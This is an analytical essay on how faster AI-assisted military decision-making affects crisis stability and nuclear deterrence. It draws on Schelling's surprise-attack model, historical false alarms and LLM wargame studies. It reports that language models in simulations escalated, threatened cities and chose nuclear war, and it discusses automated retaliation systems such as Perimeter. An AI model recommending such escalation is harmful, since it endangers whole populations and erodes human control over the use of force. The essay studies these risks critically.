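In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could be driven into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may think the other is about to shoot, so each has a reason to shoot first.

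Suppose a government rates peace at 0, a war in which it strikes first at −50, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at −100. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will strike if the government waits. Waiting then costs 100*q* on average, while striking costs 50 for certain. Striking becomes the smaller loss once *q* is above 50 percent. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this tipping point the "critical risk". Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at RAND, and he later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. His formula is:

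critical risk = (peace − striking first) ÷ (peace − being struck first)

The table shows what happens to the critical risk when speed changes one of the outcomes.

| Situation | Peace | Striking first | Being struck first | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −50 | −100 | 50% |
| Speed helps the attacker | 0 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| Speed helps the defender | 0 | −50 | −60 | 83% |
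| Speed helps both | 0 | −20 | −60 | 33% |
| Starting point, but peace has become costly | −30 | −50 | −100 | 29% |

Suppose two air forces are within missile range of each other, and software lets one of them find and assign a thousand targets on the first day. It can then destroy more enemy aircraft on the ground, so fewer will come back to bomb it. Its loss from striking first falls from 50 to 20, and striking now becomes the better choice at a 20 percent risk of attack. But software can also detect a launch sooner and help get aircraft into the air before the missiles land. That reduces the harm of being struck, so the government can tolerate a much higher risk without attacking.

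Most of the systems that armies are buying reduce both the attacker's loss and the victim's. In the fourth row, speed removes 60 percent of the attacker's loss and 40 percent of the victim's, and the critical risk falls from 50 to 33 percent. When peace is worth 0, the critical risk falls whenever speed cuts the attacker's loss by a larger proportion than the victim's. Admiral Paparo's promise of "first mover advantage" in a crisis may therefore alarm a Chinese planner more than Paparo intended, because it suggests that the Americans expect to gain by going first.

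The last row of the table shows the effect of a worsening peace, which is unrelated to speed. Ellsberg pointed out that peace can get worse when, for example, a government is losing a limited war, its allies or control at home. A critical risk that had looked safely high can then drop sharply within a week. The numbers are invented and real leaders don't rate wars on a scale, so the calculation shows only whether each change raises or lowers the critical risk.

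Schelling used the gunfights of the Old West to show how to remove the advantage of striking first. A pistol let either man kill the other but did not guarantee that both would die, so the quicker draw won. If both men had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing first. A fast force is therefore most dangerous when its opponent can't survive the first blow. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. For an air force, that means hardened shelters, scattered runways and spare headquarters, none of which require quick decisions.

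### How fear feeds on itself

In Schelling's model, each side's fear of the other's fear added nothing to the risk of attack when that risk was below a threshold. He had expected such fears to make even a small risk grow. He assumed that each side had some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and that both otherwise acted rationally. With his numbers, deliberate attack became worthwhile once that chance passed 50 percent. Both sides held back if it was 20 percent on each side and attacked at once if it was 80 percent.

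The spiral appeared when he added an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with the same equipment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely that a false alarm will start a war. The other side notices the greater danger and demands less evidence too.

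The risk of a mistaken attack depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that in a crisis each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 percent, plus half of whatever chance it sees on the other side. Both settle at 4 percent, which is 2 plus half of 4. If both then cut back on checks, so that each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20 percent, which is 2 plus nine-tenths of 20. The total risk is five times as high, though the original 2 percent has not changed. If speed has also made striking first more effective, 20 percent is the point at which a deliberate attack becomes better than waiting.

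### Less time to check an alarm

How much leaders can trust a warning depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose software detects 95 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days without an attack. In a calm month, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 1,000, and an alarm would be real only about 9 percent of the time. In a crisis, they might put the chance at 1 in 50, and an alarm would be real about 66 percent of the time. That is above the 50 percent at which striking first becomes the better choice, so a government could start a war over a single alarm that has about a one in three chance of being false.

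Suppose the staff have time for a second check that is equally accurate and uses different sensors. If it finds nothing, the chance that the attack is real drops from 66 percent to 9 percent. A staff that skips this check to save ten minutes gives up that protection against a false alarm. The check has to be independent, because two tools that draw on the same corrupted feed will produce the same error.

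Leaders in past crises often had days to decide. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. On the first day, several of his advisers favoured an air strike, and he might well have ordered one if he had needed to decide that evening. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute the successful management of Cold War crises partly to "hours-long decision timelines" and direct communication between the two governments. They count shorter decision times among five factors that recur across the ways smaller wars could lead to catastrophe. Their assessment is qualitative and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

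Leaders can also run short of time without computers. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising. Once the Russians began to call up their army, each day of diplomacy seemed to reduce Germany's chance of winning. Historians disagree about whether German leaders went to war because of this timetable or used it as an excuse for a war they already wanted, but in either case it left diplomats very little time.

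### Missed signals and wars that are hard to stop

Governments in a crisis often communicate by holding back. Suppose one side keeps its bombers on the ground for a day to show that it doesn't want a fight. An officer on the other side might understand the gesture, but software that ranks targets by how exposed they are would move the parked bombers to the top of its list. If the headquarters completes several decision cycles before any diplomat asks what the pause means, the restraint will have made an attack more attractive.

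*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, raises the concern that faster decisions could cause or widen a war. They expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, and worst at recognising attempts to de-escalate. James Johnson, a nuclear strategy researcher, went further in 2020 and argued that decision support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. This is a strong conclusion to draw without a test. Human leaders also misread each other badly, as they did in 1914, and an officer who uses software to sort reports can still exercise empathy when deciding how to respond. Johnson's objection is strongest where the software recommends the response.

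Speed can also widen a war that has already begun. A slow campaign has pauses in which the losing side can offer terms and the winning side can decide it has achieved enough. If a military can strike a thousand targets on the first day, it may hit ports, power stations or a third country's bases before the defender's government has met. The CNAS think tank warned in 2021 that if combat outpaces human control, people may lose the ability to manage escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

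Attacks on command systems, which both China and the United States plan, make a war harder to stop. A government that has lost contact with its missile crews can't cancel their standing orders to fire. If each side destroys the other's communication links on the first day, the two governments may be unable to carry out a ceasefire even if they agree to one.

### Mistakes under pressure

AI systems are likely to make more mistakes in a crisis than in peacetime, because they have few past crises to learn from. Suppose a country sees signs of danger and moves its aircraft from one large base to twenty small airfields. Doing this quickly is a sensible defensive step that makes war less likely. But a model trained mainly on exercises may have learned that aircraft disperse shortly before an offensive, and it would then label the move as preparation for an attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*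 describes a related worry, that planners could rely on "brittle" recommendations from systems whose reasoning they can't inspect.

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Less than two weeks later, Patriots destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These accidents fit the fear that machines will misidentify targets and people will have no time to object.

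In another accident, in July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In this case the ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but the crew, frightened and under time pressure, misread the data and believed that an attacking fighter was descending towards them.

None of these accidents widened a war. The Patriots hit friendly aircraft, and Iran, exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq, accepted a ceasefire within weeks. An accident between two strong rivals who already expect an attack would be much more dangerous, because the victim would have more reason to think it was deliberate.

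### Flash wars

Automated systems can also cause trouble by reacting to one another. The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices, already down that day, fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. American regulators traced the start to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

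High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and began trading them back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold more. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the other programs' trades pushed the total to 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though there were no more genuine buyers. Prices could collapse without any program malfunctioning. Researchers still disagree about how much this program contributed to the collapse, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London who had placed fake orders that day.

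A military version would need two systems whose rules amplify each other. Suppose each side has software that responds to jamming by jamming back 20 percent more strongly. After 30 responses, the jamming is about 237 times as strong as at the start. If people take an hour to decide on each response, this takes 30 hours, and a minister will probably notice. If software responds every ten seconds, it takes five minutes, which leaves almost no time for anyone to interrupt.

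Speed is harmless if each side's system answers jamming with weaker jamming. If each response is 20 percent weaker than the last, less than 1 percent of the original strength is left after 30 responses, and faster software reaches that point sooner. The outcome depends mostly on whether the two sets of rules amplify or dampen each other, and neither side can test this in advance because both keep their rules secret. The Pentagon's planned advance permissions could interact with Chinese rules in the same way, because an American response might trigger the next Chinese one.

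The comparison with the stock market overstates the danger in several respects. Financial programs can trade thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while missiles take minutes to arrive and ships run out of them. Limited ammunition and distance would slow a flash war, except in jamming, cyber attacks and close-range drone fights. People also still approve most strikes outside air defence.

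In other respects, the market was much safer than a war would be. The exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover as buyers came in at the low prices. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the worst trades. In a war, sinking a ship tends to provoke retaliation, and the damage from a missile strike can't be undone. Nothing like an exchange could impose a pause on two hostile militaries, so they would have to agree on a pause beforehand.

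### A wargame at machine speed

Wong and her colleagues tested some of these ideas in a wargame with human players, which she describes in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and some changed the settings to show resolve.

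The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that." The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended and couldn't manage. The players' use of autonomy as a signal may be the most worrying part, because a commander who hands more control to machines to look determined also gives up some of the ability to back down.

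This exploratory game involved systems that did not yet exist, so its designers had to imagine how the machines would behave. The game produced a plausible path to war, but one game can't show how likely that path is.

### Language models as leaders

Language models let researchers run the same crisis many times. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days in each run. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and the researchers scored the choices for escalation. Most of the five models escalated even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most had not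 had the usual training on human feedback, in which people reward the answers they prefer. These models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly for its method.

It also lacked a comparison with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave a crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the two groups agreed on about half of them. The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state a decision. The models also failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences, so a staff that asked a model how an enemy commander would react would get much the same forecast for a cautious commander as for a reckless one.

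Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used a version of Rivera's game to test whether simple changes could make a model escalate less. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, whose average escalation score was 6.37. When they lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, from 1 to almost 0, the score fell by 48 percent, to 3.33. In a separate test, they added instructions of under 50 words asking the model to write down, before acting, some private thoughts on how to de-escalate. The score fell by 57 percent, to 2.76.

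Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a few dozen words can make a model less aggressive. But other wording may make it more aggressive just as easily, and an officer who asks for "decisive options" might do so by accident. The fall in nuclear use, from 0.08 actions per country to none, also rests on few cases, since it amounts to about six actions across eight countries and ten runs. Escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version, and the researchers didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

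### Frontier models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In three of the 21 games, a model played against a copy of itself. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally made a nuclear action more severe than the model had chosen, and only that side knew it was an accident.

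Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. He seems to have counted every choice above a certain rung of the escalation ladder, which would include threats to attack cities, so the true figure may be lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2 from a lower nuclear option to the highest. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

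The result most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 escalated further when the game's story included a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, and twelve gave the players between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening enemy cities or worse. Testing it only in games without a deadline would have missed this escalation.

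But the deadline in this game did not rush the models. They had as long as they needed to work out each move, and they knew from the deadline when a losing position would become final. Their situation was closer to that of a leader who sees an advantage slipping away than to that of an officer with 72 seconds to check a target. The deadline games also had more desperate scenarios. In one, Payne told each player that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. He had in effect written Schelling's worst case into the instructions, and in one of these games Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

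The scoring also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more severe action gained territory. Payne found it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, but under those rules a concession usually lost territory, and losing enough territory meant losing the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer versions would soon replace the models, as they have.

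### Is it the model or the game?

The rules of a war game may greatly affect whether AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI play two nuclear states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered.

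If they are right, the danger comes partly from the people who write the goals. Armed forces usually ask their staffs how to achieve an objective, rather than how to reach a settlement that both sides can accept. The designers gave Red the same kind of instruction.

The largest test so far used single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by up to 8 percentage points. Changing the country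 that the model was advising had a larger effect. The rate of nuclear choices was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

The answers also varied from run to run. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once may therefore act on an answer that came up by chance. Asking five times takes only seconds and would reveal any disagreement.

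Part of the gap between a rate below 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent of games comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as an opponent who fights back, rules that reward escalation, and the way Payne counted.

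The same arithmetic applies to a real headquarters that consults a model more often because it can. Suppose a staff asks for a recommendation twice a day during a three-day crisis, and each answer has a 2 percent chance of proposing nuclear use. The chance of at least one such proposal is about 11 percent, but it rises to about 77 percent if the staff asks every hour. An officer would still have to accept the proposal, and answers to similar questions are probably not independent, so the real figures would differ. But a small error rate per decision is less reassuring when there are more decisions.

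### How speed could calm a crisis

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. Suppose enemy missiles need 20 minutes to reach an air base, and the staff take 12 minutes to work out what the radar shows. The commander has eight minutes left to decide. If software does the staff's work in two minutes, the commander has 18. This is the best argument for speed in a crisis, but it holds only if the commander's superiors don't then demand an earlier response.

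Better information can also prevent retaliation for a mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, but it carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile and held its fire, and India admitted the error two days later. Good tracking probably helped, since the Pakistanis could see a single missile and no second wave. It probably also helped that the two countries were not in a crisis. Pakistan would have found the same missile harder to ignore during a week of border fighting.

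Schelling concluded from his model that a government can gain when its enemy's warning system improves, and should in some cases even pay for the improvement. An enemy who is confident of seeing a real attack has less reason to respond to a false alarm. Plans to blind the other side at the start of a war have the opposite effect, because they give each side a reason to act before it loses its sensors and communication links.

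Speed is also unlikely to start a war by itself. A RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that when deterrence fails, an individual technology has typically helped make the failure possible but is rarely its main cause. The researchers saw the greatest risk where several technologies together aggravate the older causes of war. By that account, fast targeting software matters most when a government already feels threatened, its forces are exposed and its sensors are under attack.

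Finally, a simulated player that chooses nuclear war doesn't risk its family, country or place in history, as a president would. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several crises with real deadlines, and that record is much better evidence about leaders than any number of games between models. But armed forces are already using language models to draft options for commanders, so we may learn something from the simulations about the advice those commanders will receive. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research how often people under pressure would follow that advice.

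## What does the race mean for nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence works when an enemy believes it can't escape retaliation. A faster conventional force can weaken that belief if it can find the other side's missiles or cut communications with them before anyone orders a launch. Governments that fear this may make their own nuclear weapons quicker to fire. There is almost no public evidence that AI has led any government to do this, so the concern rests on reasoning, Cold War history and a few recent attacks.

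### Less time to order a launch

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, but it might take only a few between India and Pakistan. A government that doubts it can respond in time has two quick remedies. The first is launch on warning, which means firing once sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. The second is pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if, for example, they lose contact with the capital. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this kind of permission in the late 1950s.

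Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official until 2024, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how faster conventional war could make both remedies more tempting. A country may fear that it will lose too quickly to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons, or that the first wave of strikes will kill the people who would make that decision.

Suppose a government needs 40 minutes to confirm an attack, reach its leader and send out an order. New targeting software cuts the time its enemy needs to find and destroy the government's command bunkers from two hours to 30 minutes. Digging deeper bunkers would take years, but by next week the government could drop the confirmation step or let 20 regional commanders fire if they hear nothing from the capital. If each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, there is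 about a 2 percent chance that at least one will.

Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt this chain of events. Nuclear states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so their plans allow for stress and short deadlines. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share a command network.

### Tracking launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines survive a first strike by hiding. Suppose a truck carrying a nuclear missile can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and an attacking missile flies for 20 minutes. If the attacker's headquarters takes 60 minutes to act on a sighting, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 8,900 square kilometres when the missile arrives. A 15-minute decision shrinks the circle to about 1,700 square kilometres, and an instant decision shrinks it to about 560. The area grows with the square of the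 time between sighting and impact, so an army that speeds up its headquarters to catch ordinary rocket launchers also gets much better at hunting nuclear ones, even if it doesn't intend to.

Even the smallest circle is far too big for a conventional warhead. The attacker would have to watch every launcher in the country at once until the missiles arrived, while the crews tried to hide. Horowitz thinks this would deter most attackers. He is also doubtful about tracking submarines. Navies could place sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the US Navy has tried to train software to track submarines better than people can. But underwater drones have small batteries and poor communications, and a navy would need a very large number of sensors.

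Having more launchers also makes a force harder to destroy completely. If an attacker has the same independent chance *k* of destroying each of *n* launchers, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *k*^*n*.

| Launchers | Attacker destroys each with 90% probability | Attacker destroys each with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% |

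Better tracking that raised *k* from 90 to 99 percent would nearly disarm the country with ten launchers and make little difference to the one with 500. One surviving launcher may not be enough to deter, but a leader considering a first strike has to worry about even one. The formula assumes that launchers fail independently, but a stolen code or a hacked network could disable many together, which would make a large arsenal less safe than the table suggests.

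A government can't see the enemy's value of *k*, so it has to guess. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find every launcher, even if the attacker had an AI far more capable than people. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to launch in a crisis.

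### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

Many countries use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional war, which researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), call entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy who sees an Iskander battery moving can't tell from the vehicles which kind of warhead is loaded.

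This makes the Chinese and American plans for attacking command systems more dangerous. Suppose that on the first day of a war over Taiwan, American hackers shut down a Chinese network to delay attacks on American ships. If the network also carries orders to nuclear units, leaders in Beijing would lose contact with some of their deterrent, and this would look much like the opening of a nuclear attack. China could cause the same alarm in Washington by blinding American warning satellites to weaken missile defences.

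The United States has acknowledged using cyber attacks alongside its strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. American planners also have a doctrine called "left of launch", which aims to disable enemy missiles before they fly. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the military is building AI into the systems that would predict a launch and pick what to disable. If such a system wrongly predicted a launch, the United States would be attacking a nuclear force that was not about to fire.

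Conventional attacks have hit nuclear forces several times without causing a nuclear war. Ukraine has used drones against Russian strategic bombers and an early-warning radar. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to include drones among the air attacks that might justify nuclear use, but it has not used nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to mistake the drones for the start of a nuclear strike.

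The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan was a harder test. Indian missiles hit an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, counts as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. Within hours, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. The two countries kept control of the crisis and agreed a ceasefire the same day, but this is only one case, and a longer war would have given each side more chances to misread the other.

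### The Moon and the five missiles

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Its signals had bounced off the Moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the report before anyone told the president, as the political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts in an article summarised by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States very unlikely, but the radar couldn't take account of that. The 99.9 percent figure measured how well the echoes matched a missile attack, under rules that didn't account for the Moon.

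The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when its satellite system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the sensors. Petrov judged that the alarm was false because an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radars showed nothing.

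Hypothetical numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Given the alarm alone, a real attack and a fault might have seemed equally likely. If only 1 in 1,000 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but 9 in 10 faults would show so few, the odds against a real attack are 900 to 1. The satellite system could measure how much the flashes looked like missiles, but no sensor could supply the 1 in 1,000 figure, which depends on Petrov's knowledge of how a sane enemy would start a nuclear war.

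Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Orlando writes that he did nothing, and SIPRI writes that he chose not to report the alarm. According to Horowitz, he reported a malfunction, which matches what Petrov told the BBC in 2013. People also disagree about how close the world came to war. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that satellite warning alone would probably not have been enough to trigger one. If Podvig is right, Petrov was one of several safeguards.

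The lesson for AI depends on how a warning centre uses it. Horowitz fears that a centre that trusts its software will employ fewer watch officers, or that the officers who remain will stop doubting it. But software that checked several kinds of sensor at once might have recognised the reflections in 1983 as a false alarm before Petrov had to.

### Perimeter

Soviet engineers also worried that a real attack might leave nobody alive to respond, so they built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Horowitz writes that, according to most accounts, Perimeter was designed to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack the United States. The American system automated only the delivery of the launch order to dispersed commanders, after a person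 had sent it.

Experts still dispute how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some former officials described a crew in a bunker who had to approve the launch, while others described versions that needed no crew. This disagreement matters because a crew could do what Petrov did. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but he gave few details that outsiders could check.

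Advocates of a dead hand argue that it makes retaliation certain, even if an attack destroys part of the command network. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, thought it also made leaders more patient, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether an alarm is real. This is the best argument for automation, but it holds only if the system never registers an earthquake or an accident as an attack. The system also can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret.

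Orlando reports that some experts now want a version that uses AI, because hypersonic missiles and radar evasion could leave a leader as little as three minutes to decide. A machine could respond within that time, but it would also remove any chance of correcting a mistake like the one in Greenland.

### What is public about AI in nuclear command

Nuclear states keep their command systems secret, and outsiders know most about the American one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. But he considers indirect use "all but certain", because intelligence tools, conventional sensors and planning software all shape what nuclear commanders believe. The Air Force alone has more than 100 separate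 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary networks feed into them. A president could therefore unknowingly receive advice that AI had helped to write.

Later accounts of the American system differ somewhat. In March 2026 Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it analyses large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In June the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on AI to protect nuclear networks from hackers. Both can be true, since a command can use AI heavily for analysis without giving it a role in launch orders.

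The clearest activity is in early warning. Existing American systems are semi-automated, and people interpret what they detect. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to remove false tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate how likely it is to be a missile. Software can also check for the odd readings that a broken sensor produces.

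In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for a tool that would combine radar, satellite images and intelligence reports into a single picture of missile and space threats. It must display results within five seconds of receiving data and attach a confidence score to its alerts (Military Times, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). It is meant to serve both analysts and "automated workflows". The five-second limit covers only processing and does not restrict how long a person may take to decide. The request does not call for the tool to control nuclear weapons, but conventional and nuclear systems overlap in their warning data. An officer who sees "99.9 percent" should know what the figure measures, and the Greenland alarm shows how easily it can be misunderstood.

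Russia has described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate on its own once launched, and President Putin announced a test in October 2025. Analysts have long disagreed about how close the drone is to entering service. Most of the major nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but outsiders cannot check what happens in their command centres.

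### Horowitz on trust and survivable forces

Horowitz concedes that this evidence is too thin to settle whether AI will make nuclear war more likely, and instead offers a theory of when it would. Part of the theory concerns the gap between how well a technology works and how well people think it works. He expects this gap to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, people expect too much of the technology and fall into automation bias. A warning centre may trust software that has learned mostly from simulations, since there is no record of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz considers this stage the most dangerous. Later the technology improves, but accidents and disappointment have led people to trust it less than they should. Horowitz compares this trust gap to the slowness of Union generals in the American Civil War to adopt repeating and breech-loading rifles that already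 worked. In a nuclear crisis, an officer might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false. With experience, people finally reach calibration, where their trust roughly matches how reliable the technology is.

An early accident could turn an organisation against a useful AI tool for years. A little distrust might even be healthy in a warning centre, because it keeps officers looking for errors. Horowitz also expects the danger to be greatest if AI improves at a moderate pace, because armed forces may then deploy tools that are impressive but still have serious faults. If AI improves very fast, it may become reliable before anyone puts it to dangerous use, and if it improves slowly, armed forces will probably leave it alone.

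Horowitz also argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. A government that knows its submarines will survive gains little from an automatic trigger and would bear the risk of a mistake, while one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first hour may think the risk worthwhile. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons also fits this pattern, because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

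The type of government could also matter. An autocrat who distrusts his officers might prefer a machine that can't refuse an order or join a coup. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that autocrats are especially unwilling to hand the launch decision to anyone or anything else. Both arguments fit a ruler who keeps the launch decision but automates everything below it, which would remove the people most likely to notice a mistake.

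### The pessimists

SIPRI's researchers accept that large and varied arsenals will probably stay secure for now. But they worry that AI outside the nuclear system can still cause nuclear escalation by hurrying leaders and shaping what those leaders believe about an enemy. A secure second strike doesn't stop an officer from trusting a bad recommendation. The researchers see particular danger where forces are ready to launch within minutes, as in Russia and the United States.

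The two countries with the largest arsenals, and the best reasons to feel secure, keep launch on warning as an option, which fits poorly with Horowitz's theory. He could answer that this option dates from the Cold War and protects missiles in fixed silos, which are vulnerable even when submarines are not. His claim is also about how states will use AI, all else being equal, not about their alert levels. Still, the example shows that a government can have a secure second strike and keep a risky posture for decades.

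CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) judges the danger of a use of AI by what role people keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Only the last is closely related to how many weapons would survive an attack. Even a country with 14 missile submarines is vulnerable if every report its president sees has passed through one corrupted program.

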